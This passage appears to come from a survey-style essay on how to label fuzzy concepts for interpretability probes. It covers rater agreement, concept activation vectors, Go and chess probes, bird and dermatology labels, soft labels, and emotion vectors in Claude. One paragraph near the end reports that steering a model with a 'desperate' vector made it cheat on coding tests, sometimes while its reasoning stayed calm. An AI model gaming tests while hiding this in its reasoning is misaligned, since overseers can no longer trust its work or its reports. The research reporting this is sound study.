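Some concepts have no sharp cut-off. Nobody can name the exact height at which a man becomes tall. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann held in 1945 that stricter rules can remedy this kind of vagueness. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) gives the example of everyone agreeing to call a man tall if he is at least 1.835 metres in height. A program can easily apply that rule. Another researcher might prefer 1.80 metres, but the two sets of labels would differ only for men between the two heights. Researchers can also avoid choosing a cut-off by using height itself as a graded label or by leaving out the borderline cases.

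Other concepts depend on many loosely related criteria. Ludwig Wittgenstein's example in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) is the word "game". Many games have winners and losers, but a child throwing a ball at a wall and catching it has neither. Many involve competition, but patience is a card game for one. Some need skill, some luck, and ring-a-ring-a-roses needs little of either. Wittgenstein called these overlapping similarities *family resemblances*, because members of a family share build, features and temperament in varying combinations. A program that required any one of a game's typical features would exclude some games, and a program that accepted anything with at least one would include elections and job interviews.

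Even criteria that have always gone together can separate later. Waismann called this possibility *open texture*. A word has open texture if there could be a case in which neither its established use nor the facts determine whether it applies. Shapiro and Roberts quote a dictionary entry by Simon Blackburn that gives "mother" as an example. Speakers could once assume that the woman who produced the egg also gave birth. Medical technology has separated the two roles, and the word's older use does not settle which woman is the real mother. A program written before the change could have labelled every earlier case correctly and would still have no correct answer for the new ones.

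Waismann thought that no set of rules could close all such gaps in advance. Shapiro and Roberts point out that speakers can usually deal with a new case when it arises. They can decide the case, let the word take on two meanings, or invent a term such as "gestational mother". *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* criticises Waismann for, among other things, seeming to think that people can draw boundaries only with definitions. This matters for labelling because a well-chosen set of examples can also draw a boundary.

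With a third group of concepts, people disagree about the concept itself. *Essentially Contested Concepts* (Gallie, 1956) begins with two disputes about a picture. If people disagree about whether it is painted in oils or tempera, they agree about what the words mean and can examine the paint. If they disagree about whether it is a work of art, examining the picture may not help, because they may disagree about what counts as art. Gallie called a concept *essentially contested* if its proper use inevitably involves endless disputes of this sort. Such a concept must express approval of an achievement that has several parts, which people can reasonably rank in different orders of importance. The achievement must be able to change form in ways nobody can predict, and each side must recognise that others dispute its use of the word.

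Gallie considered the objection that such disputes merely confuse two concepts that share a name. He answered by imagining a championship, in a game like skittles, that has no points or judges. One team bowls for speed, another for accuracy, and the supporters of each claim that it plays the game best. Gallie argued that the teams are competing for the same title, not just pursuing different aims, if they all developed their styles by imitating the same model of how to play but emphasized different features of it.

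Jacobs and Wallach consider fairness contested in this way. Computer scientists have proposed competing mathematical definitions of fairness, and Jacobs and Wallach regard the debate over these definitions as a debate about values that looks like one about measurement. Suppose six out of ten raters call a hiring rule fair. A majority vote would label the rule fair, but the other four raters have not necessarily made an error, so there may be no error rate η to estimate. A researcher can define each conception of fairness separately and train a probe for each. These probes can show whether the network's activations contain information about each conception, but they cannot settle which conception should be called fairness.

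A concept can also be clear while the facts remain hidden. US courts use a system called COMPAS to estimate the risk that a defendant will commit another crime. Whether someone has reoffended is fairly definite, but nobody has a complete record of all crimes. The COMPAS documentation therefore defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. A program can look up arrests, but this proxy label misses every crime that doesn't lead to an arrest, and it counts people arrested by mistake. Lying raises a similar problem because it depends on what the speaker believes.

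Finally, a network may use a concept for which people have no word. Wittgenstein imagined a language that has names only for combinations of colours, so that "U" means a rectangle that is half red and half green. A speaker of that language studying a network that detects red would not know what to label. People may have the same problem with a network that groups things in unfamiliar ways.

### Drawing a boundary anyway

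Wittgenstein's own discussion gives a good reason to think the method can work for fuzzy concepts. He wrote that nobody has drawn a boundary around the concept of a game, but that we can draw one "for a special purpose". People measured distances in paces before anyone defined a pace as 75 centimetres, and those who need the definition can use it. Similarly, a researcher who wants to know whether a network distinguishes games from work can choose a definition for the study and write a program that labels examples by it.

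He added that people manage without definitions too, explaining what a game is by describing several and saying that these and similar things are called games. He did not consider this a poor substitute for a definition, since a definition can also be misunderstood. Training a probe from examples is similar in that nobody has to write down the rule that connects them. But when one person gives examples to another, the two already share a great deal, and the learner can ask questions. A probe has only the labels and the activations, so if all the examples of games involve a ball, it may learn to detect balls instead of games.

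Wittgenstein also saw a limit to this freedom. He compared a sharpened concept to a clear drawing of a blurred picture. Several clear rectangles would be reasonable versions of a blurred red rectangle, but if all the colours in the picture run together, a circle or a heart would do just as well, and no drawing is right. He thought that anyone who looks for definitions in aesthetics or ethics faces the second case. The equivalent in a probing study is a label that the researcher can compute exactly but that few people would accept as a label for the concept in the study's title.

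How well the third premise holds depends on the kind of fuzziness. An agreed cut-off is enough to label tallness, and a varied set of examples may be enough for games. People can also draw a boundary for fairness, but each side will draw a different one. A boundary does not help when the facts are hidden, because an annotator with a perfect definition of a lie still doesn't know what the speaker believed. People also cannot draw a boundary around a concept they have not thought of yet.

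### What human raters can supply

The last premise concerns reliability and scale together. Human raters disagree with one another, and the share of items on which they agree can make their labels seem better than they are. Suppose two raters read the same 100 comments and flag the toxic ones:

| | Rater B flags | Rater B does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A flags | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Rater A does not flag | 8 | 72 | 80 |
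| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

They agree on 12 + 72 = 84 comments, so their raw agreement is 0.84. Much of this would happen by chance, because both leave most comments unflagged. If each had flagged 20 comments at random, both would be expected to flag 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the comments, and neither would flag 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. The agreement expected by chance is therefore 0.68. *Cohen's kappa* measures how far the raters get from chance towards perfect agreement:

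κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Kappa depends on how common the flags are. If each rater had flagged half the comments and they had still agreed on 84, chance agreement would have been 0.5 and kappa 0.68.

These figures give an error rate if we assume that each comment really is toxic or not, and that each rater gets any comment wrong with probability η, independently of the other. The raters then agree with probability (1 − η)² + η², which equals 0.84 if η is about 0.088. At that rate, only about 14 of the 100 comments are really toxic, and nearly 8 of each rater's 20 flags are wrong. Toxic comments are rare, so even a small error rate on the harmless ones makes a large share of the flags wrong. If a researcher built a balanced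 dataset from one rater's labels, with equal numbers of flagged and unflagged comments, about 20% of its labels would be wrong.

Additional raters help if their errors are independent. A majority vote among three such raters would be wrong about 2% of the time. If all three habitually flag swear words, the vote will contain the same mistake, and kappa could still be 1. High agreement shows that a labelling procedure is consistent, but not that it is valid. Low agreement can come from carelessness or from an honest dispute about the concept.

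*A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) reports that the human effort of annotating every concept limits the large-scale use of concept bottleneck models, and that some researchers now use language models to do the annotation. Having several people check each label is a common way to correct a dataset, but *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) warns that this can be exorbitantly expensive for large datasets.

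However, a probe may need far fewer labels than the 100,000 per graded concept in the AlphaZero study. Klein trained probes on samples of 2,000 texts, and in every setting the best probe had an AUROC above 0.96. At ten seconds per label, one person can label 2,000 texts in less than six hours. For 209 concepts, as in the chess study, labeling would take about 1,200 hours instead of 58,000. The labels used to score the probe need the most care, but there can be fewer of them. If a probe is right on 90% of 400 carefully checked inputs, the standard error of that figure is only 1.5 percentage points.

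These estimates hold only if the concept is quick to judge and easy to find. If each judgement takes five minutes, as it might for a long, subtly misleading argument, 2,000 labels take 167 hours. If only one text in a hundred contains the concept, a rater has to read about 100,000 texts to find 1,000 examples, which takes 278 hours even at ten seconds each. People can write examples instead, but these may share a style that real ones lack, which would create a new confounder.

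The fourth premise is right that hand labels are seldom as consistent as a program's, but that does not make them too poor to use. For a concept that people recognise quickly and broadly agree on, a few thousand labels and an estimate of their error rate may be enough. The premise is much stronger for concepts that are rare or slow to judge, and for hidden states, where more raters may only repeat the same guess.

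### Finding only what was asked for

Even if every label were perfect, probes could detect only the concepts that researchers thought to test. If a network relies on 300 concepts and researchers test 209 of them, high scores on all 209 will not reveal the other 91.

The AlphaZero researchers still began with known concepts because they first wanted to find out whether the network had anything in common with human thinking about chess. They reasoned that if probes found no familiar concepts, further study was unlikely to make the network understandable, but if probes found many, a deeper investigation might find more. The list of concepts doesn't have to be complete for this purpose, or for checking one particular thing, such as whether a medical classifier relies on the patient's sex.

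Methods that search for concepts without labels avoid the restriction, but they only postpone the labelling. Sinha and Zhang describe a trade-off in which models that learn their own concepts need no annotators and work at any scale, but are less trustworthy because people must then work out what each concept means.

Researchers can estimate how much a fixed list leaves out. In Pálsson and Björnsson's comparison, the hand-written concepts left more than half of the variation in the Stockfish network's evaluations unexplained. Some of the remainder may come from listed concepts that the network combines in a way a weighted sum cannot reproduce. The rest would have to come from features missing from the list, which the calculation does not identify.

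## Concepts defined by examples that people label

When a researcher defines a concept by examples instead of a rule, anything else the examples have in common becomes part of the concept.

### Concept activation vectors

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues turned this idea into a method in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2018) and tested it mainly on image classifiers. To study the concept "striped", a user collects pictures of striped things. Some experiments used only 30 pictures from a search engine. The pictures need not come from the network's training data, and "striped" need not be one of its classes. The user adds random pictures as counterexamples, runs both sets through the network, and trains a linear classifier to separate their activations at one layer. The *concept activation vector* is the direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the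 striped examples.

Up to this point the method is a linear probe trained on a small set. Kim and colleagues also measured how much a class depends on the direction. Let h(z) be the network's score for "zebra", computed from the activation z, and let v be the concept vector scaled to length 1. For one picture, the sensitivity of the zebra score to stripes is

S = lim (ε → 0) [h(z + εv) − h(z)] / ε = ∇h(z)·v,

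where the gradient ∇h(z) lists how fast the score changes with each number in z. This amounts to steering by a vanishingly small step, so it does not push the activation far from normal. Suppose v is (0.6, 0.8) and three zebra photographs have the gradients (2, 1), (1, 0) and (1, −2). Their sensitivities are 2.0, 0.6 and −1.0. The final score for the class is the share of its pictures with a positive sensitivity, here two thirds. Because only the sign counts, a concept that raises every zebra's score by a trace would get a perfect 1.

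Any set of pictures, even a random one, produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times with a new batch of counterexamples each time, and keep a concept only if a t-test shows that its average score differs from 0.5. The results for well-known networks often matched common sense. For example, red mattered for fire engines and stripes for zebras. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) found that the variance of the vectors falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of random examples, so using four times as many should halve the standard deviation.

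Neither the t-test nor a larger N protects against poorly chosen examples, because every run uses the same pictures from the user. Kim and colleagues trained a vector on pictures of CEOs and used it to sort pictures of stripes. The top three were pinstripes, which they link to the suits and ties a CEO may wear. They suggest using such sorting to reveal biases in an example set, although someone still has to recognise the bias.

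Better counterexamples can also help. Kim and colleagues trained a vector for stripes using dotted and meshed textures as counterexamples instead of random pictures, so the classifier had to learn what distinguishes stripes from other patterns. Similarly, counterexamples showing other people in suits would keep a classifier from relying on suits to recognise a CEO.

### Comments on Go games

Experts have written a great deal about some fuzzy concepts, and researchers can turn this text into labels. In *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) tried this with Go, a board game in which players surround territory and capture stones. Some Go terms are easy to define, such as atari, a threat to capture stones on the next move. Sente, which has to do with influence and tempo, is vague, and the researchers did not try to write a rule for it.

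The researchers collected 10,000 games that volunteers, from amateurs to professionals, had annotated move by move for a teaching website. The 9,524 games on full-size boards contained 458,182 comments, with a median length of 14 words. The researchers labeled each position according to which of 30 common Go terms appeared in its comment. They then trained linear probes to predict these labels from the activations of two networks. One network was trained to imitate human players, and the other, ELF OpenGo, was trained by reinforcement learning.

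| Term | Rough meaning | AUROC, imitation network | AUROC, ELF OpenGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pincer | Attack on a corner approach | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Ko | Repeating capture sequence | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Atari | Threat to capture | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Eye | Surrounded empty space | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Force | Requiring an immediate response | 0.58 | 0.58 |

The researchers also wrote programs that detect cuts, eyes, ladders and walls on the board. Probes for these labels had an average AUROC of 0.96 in the imitation network and 0.98 in ELF OpenGo, compared with 0.68 and 0.70 for probes for the terms in the comments.

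Most of this gap probably comes from the labels, as Tomlin and colleagues also think. Commentators often leave out an atari because both players can see it, and they sometimes discuss one that never happened in the game. Suppose 1,000 positions divide like this:

| | Comment mentions atari | Comment does not |
|---|---|---|
| Atari on the board | 30 | 270 |
| No atari on the board | 10 | 690 |

A perfect detector of ataris would flag 30 of the 40 positions with a mention (75%) and skip 690 of the 960 without one (72%). For a detector that outputs only yes or no, the AUROC is the average of these two rates, 0.73, which is also the ELF OpenGo probe's score for "atari". The counts are invented, so the match is a coincidence, but the example shows that a network could represent ataris perfectly and still give a score this low.

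A high score is also ambiguous. As a control, the researchers trained probes for 60 ordinary words. Go terms were significantly easier to predict overall, but the word "opponents" reached 0.85 and 0.89, higher than most of the Go terms in the table. The researchers suspect that such words correlate with particular Go concepts.

The probes predicted commentators' mentions best from the later layers and the programmed patterns best from the early ones. Tomlin and colleagues take this as a sign that commentators write about high-level abstractions that rules cannot easily describe. But commentators also choose what to mention, and they presumably mention an atari when it matters for the next move. The later layers are closest to the network's choice of move, so the probes may be detecting a concept's importance as well as its presence. Eyes, cuts and walls have both kinds of label, so testing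 the mention probes against the programmed labels would help to separate importance from presence.

### Chess positions chosen by experts

Silence is less of a problem when experts choose examples to illustrate a concept. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) used such examples in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* to study a chess network that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. For standard chess, they used six concepts from the Strategic Test Suite, a set of 1,500 positions that experts had selected and labelled with strategic concepts. They also had strong players annotate 240 new positions, 40 per concept, from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the back-rank pieces and so makes memorised openings useless.

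The table gives some accuracies for probes that the researchers trained on standard chess. A knight outpost is an advanced square where a knight is hard to drive away.

| Concept | Method | Standard chess | Chess960 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn play in the centre | Concept vector | 85.7% | 74.6% |
| Knight outposts | Concept vector | 83.6% | 72.4% |
| Knight outposts | Logistic regression | 79.6% | 67.9% |
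| Centre control | Concept vector | 77.2% | 72.9% |
| Centre control | Logistic regression | 70.6% | 69.2% |

Lomasov and colleagues describe the fall in accuracy as 10–20%, although their results range from 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points. They conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns and lacks an abstract understanding of the concepts. Accuracy fell for all six concepts with all three of their probing methods, so the overall decline is probably real. The network's rating also drops from 2750 to nearer amateur level in Chess960, which fits their conclusion.

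The fall for a single concept is less certain. If the test for a concept had 40 examples and 40 counterexamples, an accuracy of 72% would have a standard error of about 5 percentage points, and the four-point fall for centre control could easily be chance. The three methods are not independent checks either, because they use the same positions.

How the experts chose the positions matters more. The two sets come from different sources and experts, who may have meant slightly different things by "centre control". If so, a probe trained on one group's examples would do worse on the other's, even if the network's activations captured both meanings. The Chess960 annotators also picked positions that clearly illustrated a concept. This makes the labels more reliable, but the results give little evidence about the borderline positions that make the concept fuzzy.

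Training probes on Chess960 positions alone could show whether the concepts are readable there at all. For advances of the f-, g- and h-pawns, the concept vector trained this way was right 68.7% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the one trained on standard chess. Lomasov and colleagues suggest that Chess960 positions are harder for the network. However, the probe had 1,024 weights and only about 32 examples of the concept in each training round, so a shortage of data could explain the lower accuracy equally well.

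Lomasov and colleagues also found that probe accuracy fell from 70–85% in the early layers to 50–65% by layer 15, and they describe the later representations as alien. As with AlphaZero, the later layers may instead have discarded the information after using it, or stored it nonlinearly. They report no probes on the raw board, so the success in the early layers may be due in large part to how the input encodes the pieces. Their results show that these probes transfer imperfectly to unfamiliar positions. To show that the network lacks the concepts, they would need to test how it plays in positions that require them.

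### Bird labels and leakage

A concept bottleneck model needs labels for all its concepts. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) point out that annotating m concepts costs m times as much as annotating one. As a result, few suitable datasets exist. Of the 123 papers they reviewed, 72 used CUB, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with labels for 312 attributes, such as bill shape.

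*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) examines the labels in CUB. A single crowd worker annotated each photograph. To reduce noise in the labels, most studies keep 112 attributes and replace the workers' answers with a majority vote over all photographs of a species. Every photograph of a species then has the same labels, including a leg colour even if the photograph doesn't show the bird's legs. When males and females have different plumage, photographs of the less common plumage in the dataset get the wrong labels.

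The species labels match the workers' answers for only about 82% of photograph-attribute pairs, and for only 84% when the workers were sure of their answers. A model that reported exactly what the workers saw would therefore score about 82% on the species labels. The two standard models in the audit score about 95%. Saralajew and colleagues' explanation is that the models recognise the species and predict its typical attributes, whether or not they are visible.

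They then tested how well the attributes alone identify a species. They gave classifiers only the workers' 112 answers for each photograph, and the best classifier named the right species 37.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% for guessing. Published concept bottleneck models commonly exceed 70%, although they are supposed to decide from the same attributes.

Part of the difference comes from *leakage*, in which the concept scores pass the second stage information about the class that is not part of what the concepts mean. If a model gives "red wing" a score of 0.81 for one species and 0.84 for another, a person reads both as "yes", but the second stage can use the difference to tell the species apart. Rounding the scores to yes or no removes this difference, but it does not help if the "yes" is based on features of the head that identify the species.

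The gap between 37% and 70% does not measure leakage, though. Saralajew and colleagues treat 37% as a reference point, not an upper limit, because the workers made mistakes and a model can capture gradations that a yes/no answer leaves out. Random mistakes also partly cancel in training, so the model's concept scores could be more accurate than the labels. The published models also learn mostly from the species labels, and a model that predicted those labels perfectly would identify every species.

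Comparing models on the same per-photograph labels is fairer. A standard concept bottleneck model trained on them reached 58%. A linear classifier given only that model's concept scores reached 57%, or 52% when the scores were rounded. A concept embedding model, a variant that attaches a list of numbers to each concept, reached 68%, but only 52% from its concept scores alone. Much of the information in that variant bypasses the scores that a user would inspect.

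To find out where the rest comes from, Saralajew and colleagues trained models on the concept labels only and measured how well a linear classifier could identify the species from the models' concept scores. The classifier was right 72% of the time when the network could use the whole image, but only 43% of the time when each concept score could depend only on a patch of 33 × 33 pixels, so most of the information about the species came from outside the patch. But the smaller view also made the concepts harder to predict, and changing the network may have had other effects.

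Even these local models often based their predictions on the wrong part of the photograph. When they were trained on species labels, the strongest evidence for a head concept was near the head in 80% of cases, but for a body concept it was near the body in only 18%. The models often used the head as a clue to the species and predicted the body concept from the species. With per-photograph labels, the figures were 59% for head concepts and 46% for body concepts. The species labels therefore caused part of the problem, and a probe trained on them could rely on the same shortcut.

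A more direct test is to blur the part of the bird relevant to a concept. In the concept embedding model, this lowered the concept's score by 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, only 0.017 more than blurring a random part did, but it changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (Huang, Lai and Yue, 2026) shows a photograph in which masking parts of the bird raised the scores of several affected concepts, while the model still named the right species.

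This undermines the main attraction of these models, that a user can correct a concept. If the beak score really tracks the species, changing it from "straight" to "hooked" gives the second stage false evidence about the species. Saralajew and colleagues did not test such corrections, so it is unclear how often they go wrong in practice.

### Disagreement among skin specialists

Crowd workers may know little about birds, but specialists also disagree about labels. In *Concordance in basal cell carcinoma diagnosis*, four dermatologists looked for seven visual signs in 204 images of skin.

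Three of the dermatologists differed from one another on an average of 0.8 to 0.9 signs per image, while the fourth differed from each of them on about 1.9. The same 2024 paper reports that the choice of labels also affected an AI tool. For one sign, a tool trained on a statistical consensus made 28 detections that a tool trained on one dermatologist's labels missed, and the second tool made 6 that the first missed.

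Agreement depends on the concept and on the people labeling it. *Interobserver agreement on line-field confocal optical coherence tomography image markers* compares six evaluators' searches for ten markers in another kind of skin image. Their kappa was 0.68 for lobules, which are rounded clusters of cells, and 0.06 for an interrupted boundary between the skin's two main layers. The experienced evaluators agreed with one another more than the novices did on every marker, so some of the disagreement came from inexperience rather than the concept.

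People usually settle disagreements by majority vote, but sometimes there is no majority. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists' diagnosis of melanoma*, an expert panel could not reach one for 33% of invasive melanomas in the earliest stage, compared with less than 3.5% in each later stage.

A vote also cannot correct an error that most annotators share. In *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned*, Li, Bigliardi-Qi and colleagues (2026) checked SkinCon, a widely used set of skin images with concept labels. Among images of the same disease, the odds that annotators had marked erythema (redness) were 0.17 times as high on dark skin as on light skin. If they marked it in half of the light-skin images, for example, they would mark it in about 15% of the dark-skin images. Redness may be harder to see on dark skin, so the figure does not show how many labels are wrong.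 But a concept model trained on the labels repeated the pattern on new images, so a clinician who missed redness on dark skin and used the model as a second opinion might find that the model had missed it too.

### Keeping disagreement in the labels

Instead of choosing a winner, a researcher can record how the votes split. *Yor-Sarc* (2026), a dataset for detecting sarcasm in Yoruba, averages three annotators' yes/no votes:

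s = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + ℓ₃) / 3,

where each ℓ is 1 for "sarcastic" and 0 otherwise. The result is a *soft label* of 0, 0.333, 0.667 or 1. The annotators were unanimous on 83.9% of the items, so for these the soft label and the majority vote are the same. The other 16.1% keep a trace of the disagreement.

A probe can learn from soft labels with the usual loss for yes/no concepts. If p is the predicted probability, the loss for one input is

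−[s log p + (1 − s) log(1 − p)].

Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to p to zero gives s/p = (1 − s)/(1 − p), so p = s. If two of three votes are positive, the loss is lowest when the probe predicts 0.667. A majority vote would turn the label into 1 and push the prediction towards 1. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that persistent disagreement between experts often reflects real ambiguity in the concept, in which case the split is the correct target and the majority label only approximates it.

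There is some evidence that training on soft labels helps. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) deals with enthymemes, arguments that leave part of the reasoning unstated. Its annotators disagreed most about the implicit ones, and majority voting tended to label these as containing no enthymeme. A model trained on soft labels detected 70.6% of the implicit cases in the test set, while a model with the same architecture and data but trained on majority votes detected 60.8%. The two models also had different training objectives, and the paper calls the results preliminary.

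Soft labels can also teach a concept bottleneck model to indicate when a concept is ambiguous. When the model in *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) was trained on disagreement labels, its ambiguity estimates had a correlation of 0.785, compared with 0.523 at best without those labels. The disagreement therefore contained information that the model could not fully recover from the inputs.

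Having several annotators label each item is expensive, and CUB has only one annotator per item. *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* therefore uses people's stated confidence as the source of soft labels instead.

In that 2023 paper, annotators spread probability over a bird's attributes, such as its colours. A significant number consistently assigned too much probability, partly because a bird can have several colours and probably also because the annotators were overconfident. Training the model on these uncertain labels made little difference to how well it later handled uncertain corrections from users.

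Three votes are also a rough measure. If half of all readers would call a comment sarcastic, three randomly chosen readers will still be unanimous one time in four.

With soft labels, the probe predicts what share of a certain group of people would call a comment sarcastic, rather than whether the comment is sarcastic. That share is definite even when the concept has no agreed boundary, and researchers can estimate it as precisely as their budget allows. But it depends on who is in the group. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* cites politeness research that found that annotators' demographics influenced their labels. For a contested concept such as fairness, one panel might give a hiring rule a soft label of 0.6, while a panel recruited elsewhere might give it 0.3.

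## Concepts described in words and labelled by a language model

People can often describe a fuzzy concept well enough for someone else to apply it, even when they cannot write a program that does so. A language model can also use such a description to label messages, 100,000 of them if necessary. This seems to directly counter the fourth premise of the argument, that nobody can supply good labels at the scale the method needs.

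A language model can label existing texts, or it can write new ones that show the concept, in which case the instruction serves as the label. Existing texts have the variety of real writing but contain few examples of a rare concept. With generated texts, a researcher can get as many examples as the study needs and keep their topic and length constant. But these texts all come from one model, which may write examples and counterexamples in slightly different styles.

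*What are They Thinking?* (Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons to train a probe even when a language model can already recognise the concept. First, a probe takes far less computation to run, so researchers can monitor many concepts at once. Second, the labelling model is given only the text, while a probe uses the activations of the network under study, which may differ from what the network's text suggests.

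### How the emotion vectors were made

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) used written examples to study Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They listed 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". For each word and each of 100 topics, they had Claude write 12 one-paragraph stories in which a character experiences the emotion, for a total of 205,200 stories. A person taking ten minutes per story would need about 34,000 hours to write them.

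The researchers then ran the stories back through Claude and computed a concept vector for each emotion:

1. They averaged the activations over each story, starting at the 50th token (a token is a word or part of a word), by which point the emotion should be apparent.
2. They averaged the results over all the stories for an emotion.
3. They subtracted the mean across the different emotions.
4. They removed directions that they had found in emotionally neutral text.

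The third step cancels whatever the stories have in common, such as being short fiction by Claude. It should also cancel the topics, since every emotion has the same 100. It does not cancel differences in how Claude treats a topic from one emotion to another. If the sad stories tended to take place in the rain, the "sad" vector would partly represent rain.

Sofroniew and colleagues added the fourth step because the vectors sometimes responded to things other than emotion. They ran neutral transcripts through the model and found the *principal components* of the activations, which are the directions along which they vary most. They took enough components to account for half of the variance. If u₁, u₂, … are these directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, the corrected vector is

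v′ = v − (v·u₁)u₁ − (v·u₂)u₂ − …

In an invented example with three emotions, each activation has two numbers. Activations on neutral text vary only in the second number, so the only direction to remove is (0, 1).

| Emotion | Mean activation | After subtracting the overall mean, (3, 4) | After removing (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | (5, 4) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Fear | (1, 6) | (−2, 2) | (−2, 0) |
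| Calm | (3, 2) | (0, −2) | (0, 0) |

If the second number tracks sentence length, the correction has removed a confounder from "fear". But it has also left "calm" with no vector, which would be a mistake if the number represented part of what calm means. In the study itself, the correction made little difference, since the qualitative findings also held without it. The correction also cannot remove a confounder that varies only in emotional writing, and Sofroniew and colleagues think some confounders from the stories probably remain.

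People checked a random sample of ten stories for each of thirty emotions, or 300 of the 205,200 stories. If all 300 showed the right emotion, we could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the stories for those thirty emotions were wrong. The check is much weaker for any single emotion, because all ten stories could plausibly be right even if a fifth of the stories for that emotion were wrong. But a few bad stories would hardly change an average over 1,200. Habits shared across many stories are a greater danger, and reading the stories one by one is a poor way to find them, because a sad story set in the rain still shows the right emotion.

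### Testing the emotion vectors

Most of the evidence for the vectors therefore comes from tests on other texts. Sofroniew and colleagues searched a large collection of documents and conversations for the passages that activated each vector most strongly, and found that these passages illustrated the corresponding emotion. They also calculated which output words each vector makes more likely. These included "desperate", "urgent" and "bankrupt" for the "desperate" vector, and "grief", "tears" and "lonely" for the "sad" vector.

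Both results could come from vectors that only track emotional vocabulary. The researchers therefore wrote twelve messages to the model, each suggesting an emotion without naming it. In one, the user's dog has died after fourteen years, and in another, someone is breaking into the user's apartment. The activations just before the model's reply generally matched the vector for the intended emotion best. Some messages still contain emotional language, though. A user who forgot a birthday feels "terrible", and another whose coworker took the credit wants to scream.

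In another test, the researchers vary only the dose in the message "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain", from safe to dangerous. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the study, reports that the "afraid" vector becomes more active as the dose rises and the "calm" vector becomes less active. Vocabulary and style can't explain this, because the words are the same in every version. The result is good evidence that these two vectors respond to the meaning of a situation, but it does not cover the other 169 vectors.

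The researchers also compared the vectors with the model's choices. They wrote 64 activities, from being trusted with something important to defrauding elderly people, and asked the model which it would prefer in each of 4,032 ordered pairs. From the answers they calculated an Elo score for each activity, the kind of rating used for chess players. Across the activities, this score correlated at 0.71 with the activation of the "blissful" vector and at −0.74 with that of the "hostile" vector.

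A vector for pleasant wording might give a similar correlation, so the researchers tested whether the vectors affect the model's choices. They steered the model with each of 35 emotion vectors while it read half of the activities, and left the other half unsteered. The "blissful" vector raised the scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale for chess, the first change would raise the chance that the model picks an activity from 50% to about 77%, and the second would lower it from 50% to about 15%. Across all 35 vectors, a vector's steering effect correlated at 0.85 with its correlation from the first experiment.

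These results show that the vectors affect the model's stated preferences, but they are weak evidence that the vectors distinguish one pleasant emotion from another, because a single direction running from unpleasant to pleasant could produce much of the pattern. Showing that "blissful" differs from "happy" requires other evidence, such as the passages that activate each vector.

Anthropic also steered the model in more complicated situations, including coding tasks whose requirements it could not meet honestly. Steering with the "desperate" vector made the model cheat on the tests more often, in some cases while its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical. This is some further evidence that the vector represents more than a desperate style of writing, since a vector for style alone should have changed the style.

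### Word cues in model-written examples

Abdelwahab and colleagues studied ambition, investigation, democracy and envy using passages that the language model GPT-4o both wrote and labelled. GPT-4o wrote two new passages modelled on each of 30,000 short passages from old books, one with the concept and one without. In one pair for ambition, Jake says he aims to reach a million followers this year, while Sarah says she needs the followers to see something. GPT-4o then labelled every new passage again from a written definition, and the researchers kept only pairs whose two labels differed.

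The pairs make it harder for a probe to rely on sentence structure, but it can still rely on vocabulary. A probe for ambition on the last layer of Llama-3-8B was right on 92% of the test passages. A second probe, trained on the average of each passage's token vectors at layer 0, was right on 87%. At layer 0, a token's vector does not yet depend on the tokens around it, so the average records which words the passage contains but not their order.

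A score of 92% is weak evidence of an abstract representation of ambition when a list of the words gives 87%, though using vocabulary is not always a mistake, since people do express ambition with words like "aim". Abdelwahab and colleagues ran two other controls. Accuracy fell to about 50% when they randomised the labels or the embeddings, and it stayed high when they cut the probe from 4,096 weights to 80. These controls make it unlikely that the probe had memorised its examples, but they cannot detect word cues, because the cues are in the embeddings and correlate with the labels.

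The researchers also had GPT-4o write 50 stories of 32 sentences in which ambition appears only in two sentences that link the paragraphs. When they trained the probe on the last token, its average output rose above 0.5 in those sentences and then fell again. When they used averaged activations, the pattern disappeared, and they concluded that the network does more than register words. The comparison is not quite fair because the average covers the whole story so far, so ten earlier sentences dilute the first ambitious one. Averaging the activations over the current sentence alone would have been a better test.

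Abdelwahab and colleagues warn that their accuracy figures may be misleading because the same model generated the training and test passages. If GPT-4o habitually uses certain phrases for ambition, a probe that learns those phrases will do well on both sets. Testing the probe on texts that people wrote for other purposes would reveal the problem. The document search in the emotion study is therefore more informative than a test on more stories by Claude would have been.

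### Bottleneck models without concept labels

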